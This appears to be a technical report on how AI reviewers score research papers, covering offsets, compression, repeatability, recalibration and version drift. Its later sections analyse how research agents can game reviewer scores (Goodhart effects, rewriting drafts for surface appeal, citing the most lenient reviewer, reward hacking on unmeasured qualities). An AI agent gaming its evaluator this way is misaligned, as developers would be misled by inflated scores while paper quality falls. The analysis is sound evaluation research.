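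All the errors in the table are large. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, the average ratings of ICLR 2024 papers had a mean of 5.11 and a standard deviation of 1.26. Giving every paper a 5.11 would therefore produce an error of about 1.26, lower than any in the table. Giving every paper an 8 would produce an error of about 3.15, close to that of Qwen3-30B-A3B without guidelines. Li and colleagues describe that model as often defaulting to the dataset's average score, but its error is too large for that. Its scores more likely clustered well above the human average.

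Root mean squared error combines a reviewer's general leniency with its mistakes about particular papers, so the NeurIPS guidelines may have made the models better judges or only less generous. A correlation with the human ratings would help distinguish the two, but the study does not report one. The models are also small by current standards, so newer ones might respond differently.

Adding up points was the worst method for every model, and the conversion contained an error. The prompt's formula turns a total of 0 into 5.5, but the prompt also gave 5 as the result for 0. With ordinary rounding, 5.5 becomes 6, which is "Weak Accept" on the prompt's scale, while 5 is "Borderline".

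### What a common record should keep

People can compare tools that use different review forms, but a shared record should keep each review as the tool produced it, with all the original fields, including subscores, written comments, quoted passages and severity labels. If the tool merges or filters comments, the record should also keep the list from before that step.

The scale should include every allowed score and its label, since "6 out of 10" could be a score on several of the forms above. The record should also include the prompt, because changing it can change the score. In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored a paper on tabular data 6 with the NeurIPS guidelines and 8 with a checklist generated from low-rated reviews. The exact versions of the model and the program around it can also affect the score, so the record should include them too. ICLR's 2026 form already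 collects some of this information from human reviewers, who must disclose how they used language models.

Converted review data should record why each missing value is missing. The form may have no overall score, the reviewer may have left it blank, the question may not apply to the paper, or a program may have failed to read the answer. A missing value should never be converted to zero or to the lowest score on the scale.

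Converted scores can go in a separate column with the formula. If the record shows that SIBYL's supervisor gave an average of 6.13 and that someone halved it, a reader who learns that the scale starts at 0 can redo the comparison.

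## Why the same score means different things

AI reviewers that fill in the same form can score the same papers very differently. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues gave six AI reviewers 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and a form with six overall ratings, from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). Five were language models, which gave ratings without writing reviews. The sixth, Jev, assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the table uses the most likely one.

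| AI reviewer | Mean rating | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 3.95 | 7% |

ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026, and none of the six reviewers comes close to that rate. A research agent that kept only drafts rated "weak accept" or higher would keep nearly everything if Jev reviewed them and discard nearly everything if Haiku did. But these averages don't show whether the reviewers disagree about which papers are good or only about how generously to score them.

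### A simple model of a score

A simple model separates the two kinds of disagreement:

score = offset + slope × quality + noise

Each reviewer has its own offset, slope and noise. "Quality" again means the average score that an unlimited number of human reviewers would give. We measure both score and quality in points above or below the average human score for the set of papers, so an average paper has a quality of 0 and the offset is easy to read.

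Suppose the human average is 5, and an AI reviewer has an offset of 2 and a slope of 0.5. Ignoring noise, it gives an 8 to a paper that people would give a 7, a 7 to one they would give a 5, and a 6 to one they would give a 3. So a 6 from this reviewer is a sign of a poor paper.

The noise in an AI reviewer's scores consists of rerun noise, which changes each time the reviewer scores the same paper, and stable errors, which don't change. For example, a reviewer that overrates papers with long titles will do so on every run, so rerunning it won't expose the mistake.

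| Property | Where it is in the model | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | The offset | Subtract the average human score from the average AI score on the same papers |
| Compression | A slope well below 1 | Find how much the AI score rises for each extra point of human score |
| Rank agreement | The slope relative to all the noise | Calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the papers (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) |
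| Repeatability | Rerun noise | Review the same papers several times and compare the scores |

If the noise is unrelated to quality, the correlation between score and quality is

bσ_Q / √(b²σ_Q² + σ_N²)

where b is the slope and σ_Q and σ_N are the standard deviations of quality and noise. The offset isn't in this formula, and compression alone doesn't lower the correlation either, if the noise shrinks with the slope. The ranking suffers when the slope shrinks and the noise doesn't, or when rounding gives different papers the same score.

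Noise in the human scores makes the measured slope smaller than the true one. If reliability is 0.663, as Huang and Zhou estimated for ICLR 2025, a reviewer with a true slope of 1 would have a measured slope of about 0.66.

### Offsets from human scores

In May 2026, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reported how far 12 models' scores were from the human average. On ICLR 2025 papers, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.81 points above that average and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 below it, a difference of 2.35 points on a 10-point scale. GPT-5.4's low scores may come partly from the prompt, which labels a 6 "Accept".

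A model's offset varies between sets of papers, so users can't rely on a single value. Llama-3.3-70B's scores were 1.50 points too high on ICLR 2023 papers and 2.43 too high on NeurIPS 2022 papers. Some of this variation comes from compression. A reviewer with a slope below 1 overrates weak papers more than strong ones, so its average error depends on the mix of papers. The ICLR 2025 sample had equal shares of orals, spotlights, posters and rejections, so about three quarters of its papers were accepted. On an ordinary batch of submissions, with many more weak papers, the same models would probably have higher offsets.

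*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared models from three companies on ICLR 2026 papers. The papers were matched by topic and divided equally among orals, posters and rejections. All the models had the same instructions and no web access.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
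| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini scored papers about two points higher than the other two models did, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none reliably rated orals above posters.

### Compression

The most extreme compression in these studies comes from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an August 2026 audit of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. From the text alone, they gave averages of 7.0 to 7.2 to groups of ICLR 2026 papers that people had scored 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. The human averages rise by 3.4 points and the models' by 0.2 at most, so the slope is no more than about

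0.2 / 3.4 ≈ 0.06

Newer models also use little of the scale. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in November 2026 on ICLR 2027 submissions, which reviewers rate from 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers also mostly gave a 2 or a 3, but they gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72 reviews of the same papers.

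Guo also had models review papers that had won awards at major conferences, which helps rule out the possibility that all the papers were mediocre. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of the 20 award papers it did not recognise. Its median estimate of a paper's rank among all submissions was the 56.5th percentile for both award papers and ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon distinguished the two groups better, with medians of 77 for award papers and 58 for ordinary submissions.

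Some of the lost information can be recovered from the models' percentile estimates, which were more informative than their ratings. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings placed an accepted paper above a rejected one 49% of the time, counting ties as half, while its percentiles did so 66% of the time. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 84% and 92%. The sample is small, but the gain makes sense because a scale of 0 to 100 lets a model separate papers that would all get a rating of 2.

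### Rank agreement

The six models that Leysen and colleagues tested as reviewers differed in how high they scored papers and also in how they ranked them. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

Models can agree much more on how papers rank than on the scores themselves. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), five models rated 2,000 ICLR papers with one rubric. Their average rank correlation was 0.60, but their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kappa measures agreement on the ratings themselves, beyond what chance would produce, so differences in leniency lower it. However, the models were rating how disruptive a paper might be, which is narrower than a full review.

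The results of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez allow a comparison with human reviewers. They report using 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but their test statistics and p-values are consistent only with 100 and 50. Assuming the smaller numbers, and again counting ties as half, accepted papers outscored rejected ones in 79% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure for human reviewers was 92%, but their scores had helped decide which papers were accepted.

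A fairer test is whether an AI reviewer agrees with people as well as another person does. Guo compared the ratings of one of each paper's three human reviewers with the average of the other two. On 99 papers, the single reviewer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with that average, and Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles had 0.44. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.42, so the model may be no better than the person, but there is little sign that it is worse. Low agreement with human scores is therefore weak evidence against an AI reviewer when people agree so little with one another.

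### Repeatability

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each for *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026). Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, did so for just over 30%. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, depending on the model.

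Voss presents this as a failure of basic reliability, but requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If all papers were equally easy to score consistently, GPT-6-Sol could pass on 56.5% of them by giving its usual score about 94% of the time (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56), and any two of its reviews of the same paper would agree about 90% of the time. Actual agreement is probably lower, because score changes are likely to be concentrated on papers near the border between two scores, where a gate's decision is also most likely to change.

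Leysen and colleagues found that when they rated papers a second time, the rating changed for 5% of papers with Jev and up to 38% with the language models, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before giving the rating. In *Review Arcade* (2026), four open-weight models reviewed papers three times each, and at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers. The models' average error barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A benchmark that reports only averages can therefore look stable even when the scores of individual papers change between runs.

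Scores can also be highly repeatable because they fall in a narrow range. A reviewer that gives every paper a 2 will be perfectly consistent. Huang and Zhou accounted for this by estimating the reliability, across repeated runs, of the scores GPT-4o-mini gave based on abstracts alone. The reliability was 0.417, so more than half of the small variation in scores was not due to differences between papers. Most of that portion was noise between runs.

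### What changes the scores

The choice of model matters, and so does the prompt. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers with five prompts, each adding instructions to the one before. The mean absolute error in the table is the average distance between the model's score for a paper and that paper's average human score.

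| Prompt | Offset | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form | +1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Adds reviewer guidelines | +1.397 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| Adds guidance on conduct and ethics | +1.399 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Adds area-chair guidance | +0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Adds past scores and a rule for lowering ratings | +0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |

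The area-chair guidance told the model to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided. This removed most of the offset but hardly changed the ranking. The final prompt told the model to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. Its average score was the closest of the five to the human average, but its ranking was the worst, so anyone choosing a prompt by offset alone would have chosen the one that ranked papers least accurately.

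Figures can raise scores too. In the August audit, adding figures to the same papers raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral-Large's by 0.1 to 0.2. The models caught fewer deliberately inserted errors when they could see the figures, so the higher scores did not come from closer checking.

Leysen and colleagues changed only the section disclosing AI use. When it credited AI with writing help, no reviewer's rating changed significantly. When it described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, Gemini 4 Argon's average rating fell by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.19. A statement that AI had done everything lowered every reviewer's average, in one case by 4.12 points. Honestly labelling a research agent's draft could therefore lower its score with some reviewers, regardless of its content.

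The error also varies by research field. Qin and colleagues adjusted the scores from each of four models to have the same average and spread as the human scores. All four models still underrated papers on learning theory, by 0.36 to 0.62 points, and overrated papers on societal AI ethics. Scores also tended to be too high for papers with longer titles and too low for papers with more formulas. These are associations, even after statistical adjustment, so lengthening a title might not change the score. The field differences could also arise because human reviewers are harsher in some fields than in others.

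Other explanations are conjecture. One is that companies train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could reward agreeable answers and make the models lenient reviewers. None of these studies tested this. A good test would compare the same model before and after such training. The low scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest that, if the effect exists, other parts of training or the prompt can outweigh it.

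Compression might also be a sensible response to uncertainty, since a reviewer that can't tell good papers from bad will make smaller errors by staying near the average. That could explain why the scores in the August audit were so close together, but not why they were close to 7, when the average human score was nearer 5.

### Adding a constant

The simplest correction is to subtract the offset. It works if the offset is the main problem and the new papers resemble the ones used to estimate it.

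Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the area-chair guidance had almost the same effect as subtracting about 1.3 points from every score. The standard deviation of the gap between the model's scores and the human ones barely changed, from 1.157 with the first prompt to 1.153 with the guidance.

Even then, the corrected scores would not be very accurate. The remaining offset of 0.199 and the standard deviation of 1.153 give a root mean squared error of about 1.17, which is only slightly better than the 1.26 from giving every paper the average human score.

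Shifting every score by a constant can't correct compression. In the August audit, subtracting 1.9 points would bring the models' average down to the human average of about 5.2. The models' scores would then be 1.8 points too high for papers that people scored 3.4, and 1.6 points too low for papers that people scored 6.8.

### Stretching the scale

To correct compression, subtract the offset and divide by the slope. In the model, this gives

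(score − offset) / slope = quality + noise / slope

Dividing the AI scores by the slope to restore the human range also magnifies their noise. With a slope of 0.06, the noise is multiplied by about 17. A 7.0 becomes roughly a 3.5, and a 7.2 becomes a 6.9. The audit averaged three reviews per paper. If each review gave a whole number, a one-point change in one review would shift the average by a third of a point, which stretching would turn into 5.7 points, enough to move a paper from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

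A milder method, which Qin and colleagues used to compare fields, matches the standard deviation of the AI scores to that of the human scores. This gives the scores a realistic spread, but part of that spread is noise. If r is the correlation between the AI and human scores and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, the root mean squared error after matching is

σ√(2(1 − r))

Giving every paper the average score produces an error of σ, and matching produces a larger error whenever the correlation r is below 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved a correlation of about 0.39 with the area-chair prompt, and at that level the error from matching is roughly 10% larger than σ.

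The linear conversion from AI to human scores with the smallest error shrinks the spread to r times that of the human scores, where r is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.39, a paper would need an exceptional AI score before its converted score moved far from the average. The user therefore has to choose between matching the spread of human scores and minimizing error.

Neither conversion can change the order of the papers. If a reviewer gives a 6 to a weak paper and a 5 to a strong one, any conversion that gives higher numbers to higher scores will keep the weak paper ahead or, at best, create a tie. Correcting each field separately could change how papers from different fields rank against each other, but it would require enough human-scored papers from each field and would not change the order within a field.

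### Matching percentiles

Another option is to select the same share of papers from each reviewer, such as the top 30%, regardless of their actual scores. This removes differences in offset and slope, as well as any uneven spacing between scores. Guo tried it with two versions of Claude Opus on 56 papers, using each version's own percentile estimates. The versions made the same decision on 46.5 papers, averaged over random tie-breaks. With their raw ratings, they had agreed on 32, about as many as expected by chance.

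The versions agreed more with each other, but not with human opinion. Switching from raw ratings to percentile cutoffs changed balanced accuracy against the initial human scores by −0.07 to +0.03 across the models tested, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

Huang and Zhou tested a similar correction on 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions. When GPT-4o-mini rated papers directly and a score of 6 counted as an accept, it rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Moving the threshold so that it rejected the correct share, 59.5%, raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa from 0.004 to 0.112. A single human reviewer, judged against the others, had a kappa of 0.341. Huang and Zhou set the threshold from the true rejection rate, which somebody screening new papers would have to guess.

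Percentiles can't separate papers that have the same score. On a smaller set of 232 papers, 87 shared GPT-4o-mini's highest score, so its scores couldn't identify a top 20. A percentile also depends on the comparison group. If a research agent writes ten bad drafts and they are ranked among themselves, three will be in the top 30%. Comparing each draft with a fixed set of outside papers, scored by the same reviewer, would avoid this.

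### Anchor papers and pairwise comparisons

A developer can give the AI reviewer something to compare the paper with, instead of converting scores afterwards. For anchor rating, Huang and Zhou showed the model three papers on similar topics along with their human scores. They chose these from 100 ICLR 2024 papers that had each received a unanimous score from human reviewers, which seemed a reliable reference point.

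In Huang and Zhou's October 2026 comparison, anchor rating did worse than asking directly for a score. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.369, compared with 0.422 for direct rating, and its offset was 2.51 instead of 2.13. They mainly blame the narrow range of the anchors. None scored above 8, and the average score of the three anchors shown with a paper had a standard deviation of only 0.93. The scores of the papers under review had a standard deviation of 2.16 and covered the whole scale from 1 to 10. Three examples with scores near 5 give little indication of what a 2 or a 9 should look like.

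This explains why anchors did not spread the scores out, but it can't fully explain the offset. The anchors averaged 5.14 and the papers under review 5.16, so a model that copied the anchors' scores would have had almost no offset. GPT-4o-mini seems to have made little use of them. A stronger model, or anchors chosen to cover the whole scale, might do better.

Pairwise comparison avoids scores during the review. The model picks the better of two papers, and a formula turns many such choices into a ranking. Huang and Zhou used Elo, a rating system from chess. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

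E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the comparison A's rating changes by 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. When two papers start with equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Beating a much higher-rated paper earns more.

On the 232 papers, Elo rejected 66.4% of those that people had scored below 6 and direct rating rejected 4.3%, but Elo's rank correlation (0.410) was no better than direct rating's. Elo rejected more of the low-scored papers because of where its scores fell, which was partly a result of Huang and Zhou stretching its ratings to run from 1 to 10. When each method rejected the correct share of the full set of submissions, direct rating had the higher kappa (0.112 against 0.079) and needed about a quarter as many model calls.

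Pairwise comparison didn't produce a better ranking in this test. It could in principle, since it makes the model evaluate the papers differently, and the results might differ with a stronger model that reads the whole paper.

### Averaging more reviews

Averaging several reviews reduces the noise between reruns and, unlike a conversion, can improve the ranking. When Huang and Zhou averaged five direct ratings from GPT-4o-mini, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.396 to 0.482 on the 232 papers. Averaging doesn't remove the errors a model repeats on every run, but using different models should reduce them if the models make different mistakes. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, December 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Single AI reviewers agreed with human scores about as well as other human reviewers did. But a panel of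 eight AI reviewers from different model families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the AI reviewers' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors limit a panel. If n equally accurate reviewers have errors with a correlation of c, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.6. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, and none made the judgements independent again while also improving the panel's scores.

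### New versions need a new fit

Any correction applies only to the model version used to estimate it. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 62% as a weak or clear accept. Opus 5.5, released in September, gave those ratings to only 10%, and no paper moved up. On 60 submissions, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A threshold that suited the older version would reject most submissions after the update.

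Telling the models the acceptance rate did not solve the problem. When the prompt asked for ratings of 3 or 4 for roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 gave them to 12%.

To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores and verdicts from both Opus versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of accepts by 35 points, out of a 51-point gap between the versions on those papers. Given the same critiques without the paper, Opus 5.5 was 14 points more generous than Opus 4.6, but it was 14 points harsher on a smaller sample where it could also see the paper. Much of the drift was in the text of the reviews, so updating only the step that turns a critique into a number would not correct it.

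The ranking changed too, though less than the ratings. The rank correlation between the two versions' percentiles was 0.73 on 57 papers. Between two runs of the same version, on a smaller sample, it was 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. Guo has registered a test of whether the two versions predict acceptance equally well, but ICLR will not announce its decisions until December 16, 2026.

Developers can detect such a change by having each new version review a fixed set of human-scored papers before they use its scores. A research agent should also rescore its old drafts with the new version. Otherwise, an unchanged draft that got a 3 from Opus 4.6 and a 2 from Opus 5.5 would seem to have got worse.

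## Why a score that predicts quality can fail as a target

A developer can use calibration to interpret scores on papers that were not written to score well with the AI reviewer. Once a research agent selects or rewrites drafts to raise their scores, its papers differ from those used for calibration, and the same relationship between score and quality may not hold. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls the evaluator the component "most exposed to gaming" because the system optimises for its scores directly.

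This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, which often occur together but call for different precautions.

### Four ways a score comes apart from quality

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. If a score is quality plus noise, a draft with a very high score is probably both good and lucky, so it tends to be worse than it looks. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, work out the size of this effect for citation counts, and the algebra carries over to review scores. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a paper that scores s points above average has an expected quality of

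ρ²s

points above average, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, a draft that scores 2 points above average is on average only half a point better than average. The top-scoring draft is still the best bet, but its score exaggerates how good it is.

Rare, very large errors make this much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with different kinds of noise. Normally distributed noise produces only a weak Goodhart effect. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. You et al. show how repeated attempts exploit such tails. If the gain from a single tweak follows a power law with exponent 3, the median of the best gain in 100 attempts is about four times the median gain from one, and all of it could disappear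 on a rerun. They chose the power law for illustration and did not estimate it from real papers.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation produces papers unlike those on which the score proved useful. Conference papers with more ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) may well be better than those with fewer. But an agent could run 200 ablations overnight, and we can't tell from ordinary papers whether a reviewer's score would still track the quality of a paper with that many. The relationship between score and quality can also change abruptly. If a reviewing program silently cut off papers after 40 pages, nothing past that point would affect the score.

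Causal Goodhart occurs when people optimise a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful researchers may tend to write frank limitations sections, but adding one to a careless study does not improve its experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimising its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

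Even an intervention that improves the work can make the score less informative. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Results on two tests may both rise, but they will probably correlate less than before, because the students now differ less in a skill that affects both. Similarly, teaching an agent to write clearly could improve all its drafts but make them harder for the reviewer to tell apart.

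Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who knows the metric and has different goals. In the classic story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. Similarly, if a developer rewarded an agent for the rise in score between its first and last drafts, the agent could increase its reward by starting with a bad draft.

### Choosing, rewriting and training

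Choosing among finished drafts doesn't change them, so causal Goodhart can't occur, although noise and extreme cases can still make the score a poor guide to quality. If long limitations sections are correlated with careful work, choosing drafts that have them will tend to select careful work.

An agent that rewrites a draft in response to its score can add whatever the reviewer likes without doing the work that usually goes with it, and it can keep trying until the score rises. The score can then rise without the paper improving. Rewriting experiments can measure how often this happens in practice.

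Training goes further, because it changes every draft the model will write from then on. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a common method that rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. The trained model produces an output z with probability proportional to

π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ)

where π₀ is the original probability, r is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A small λ means aggressive optimisation, which concentrates the model on whatever scores highest.

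Gans argues that selecting after generation lets a developer change the criterion later. A developer who has kept 50 drafts can rescore them when the reviewer changes or when another venue has different standards. A model trained hard on one score may almost never produce the drafts that would score well under the new criterion. But training avoids the need to generate and review many drafts each time, so Gans recommends it mainly where selection is impractical, with a larger λ to limit the damage from a faulty score.

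### A worked example with three kinds of draft

Gans gives a small numerical example of a score that works in ordinary use but fails as a target. The example is about a language model's answers in general, but the numbers apply equally well to drafts of a paper. The labels were added for this report.

| Draft | Probability | True quality | Surface appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
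| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flashy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% quality and 40% surface appeal, meaning anything the reviewer rewards that does not make the paper better. Over the drafts this agent normally writes, the score correlates strongly with true quality (0.88), because drafts with high surface appeal are too rare to affect the correlation much.

Gans uses the example to show that training with a small enough λ pushes average quality from 0.743 towards 0.4. This reference adds the extension to choosing the best of n drafts.

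Suppose the agent writes n independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A flashy draft wins whenever there is at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. A middling draft wins only if all n are middling, with a probability of 0.49ⁿ. A strong draft wins the rest of the time, with a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Multiplying each probability by the draft's quality and adding them up gives

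expected quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

For n = 5, that is 0.4 + 0.452 − 0.008, or about 0.84.

| Drafts written | Strong wins | Middling wins | Flashy wins | Average winning score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 18.3% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

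Choosing the highest-scoring of a few drafts helps because it removes middling ones. The selected draft's quality peaks when the agent chooses among four, and with 19 or more, the agent would do better to submit one at random. The selected draft's score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

Training follows the same curve. Average quality rises to 0.86 with λ at 0.05, then falls to 0.78 at 0.01 and 0.55 at 0.005. An agent that rewrote a draft and kept every change that raised its score could reach the bad outcome sooner, because it would not have to wait for a flashy draft to turn up by chance. After turning a middling draft into a strong one, it would go on to turn the strong draft into a flashy but worse one.

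The agent can avoid most of the harm from selection by stopping at the first draft that scores at least 0.6. It then needs about two drafts on average and gets an expected quality of 0.88, better than any choice of n in the table. This works only while flashy drafts remain rare, because an agent that had learned to write them would pass the same threshold every time.

The numbers are invented, so they show that such a reversal is possible even when the correlation on ordinary drafts is high, but not how common it is.

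### What disagreement between reviewers adds

When reviewers disagree, which draft scores higher depends partly on the reviewing tool used. The average correlation between reviewers at Agents4Science was 0.48. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two reviewers with that correlation will rank a pair of drafts in opposite orders about a third of the time.

An agent can also inflate the reported score if it can choose among reviews. If three tools are unbiased and have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of their three scores will be about 0.85 points too high on average. If one tool is more lenient than the others, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, citing that tool inflates the result further.

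Averaging the three scores would make those independent errors harder to exploit, because they would partly cancel. In the worked example, suppose a second reviewer agrees with the first about strong and middling drafts but gives flashy ones 0.36. A flashy draft then averages 0.50, so a strong draft scores highest whenever there is one, and expected quality approaches 0.9 as the number of drafts grows.

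Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove the errors they share. If the second reviewer likes flashy drafts as much as the first does, the average still ranks those drafts highest, and choosing from 100 drafts still gives a quality of 0.47. Adding reviewers also makes shared errors a larger part of the error that remains. With eight equally accurate reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the shared part grows from 30% of one reviewer's error variance to 77% of the panel's. An agent that optimises against the panel therefore faces less random noise and can more easily detect the mistakes all eight make. This is a practical concern because the reviewers in Mueller's panels made correlated errors.

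To find out whether a score is brittle, someone has to optimise it and check the result by other means. The level of agreement between two reviewers is not enough to tell. They might disagree only because each measures quality with independent, normally distributed noise of the same size. A correlation of 0.48 between their scores would then mean that each score has a correlation of about 0.69 with quality (the square root of 0.48), and choosing the top draft by either score from a larger pool would always raise expected quality. Two reviewers could also rank every draft identically because both overrate flashy ones.

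### What a limited set of measurements leaves out

A score can fail as a target because of surface appeal, but also because the reviewer may not measure some qualities at all. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that an agent optimised on a limited set of measurements will put too little effort into everything else. The proof builds on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures.

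The proof needs four main assumptions. Quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and it has a fixed budget of effort. Wang and Huang also assume that effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. If dimension i is worth wᵢ to the developer and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ, the agent behaves as if the weights were

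- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

Here λ (unrelated to the λ in training) is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions lose the most weight relative to their true value. Because the budget is fixed, effort moves from them to the measured dimensions, and the total value falls below what the same effort could have achieved.

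Suppose a paper has two equally valuable qualities, clear writing and careful data handling, and that each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The reviewer measures only the writing and gives it a reward weight equal to its true value. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on writing instead of the ideal 50%, but total value is only 5% below the maximum. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99% on writing and total value is 23% below the maximum.

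The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, so it does not show that using a score is worse than using none. An agent that would otherwise waste its effort might produce much better papers when given an imperfect score to aim for. The loss shrinks when work on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one, for example when writing a clear methods section exposes a mistake in the data. The result does not apply if the evaluation covers every dimension that matters.

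Wang and Huang expect evaluation to cover a smaller share of qualities as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, and each pair that interacts can go wrong in its own way. For example, a research agent might search the literature and run its code correctly but use the search results to pick an unfairly weak baseline. The share covered approaches zero unless evaluation resources grow roughly with the square of the number of tools.

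They also argue, too strongly, that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the reviewer. If a score rewarded every quality in proportion to its real value, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort correctly. A single number does give the agent less information about what to fix, but the distortion comes from weights that don't match each quality's real value.

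### Stating what a signal assumes

Choosing those weights means deciding what makes research valuable, and developers of AI reviewers often make that decision without stating it. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, found 23 recent papers that connect research quality with signals an AI can detect, such as reproducible results, statistical significance and preregistered analysis plans. Hullman argues that many such papers show only that an AI can detect a signal, and then assume that the signal identifies good science.

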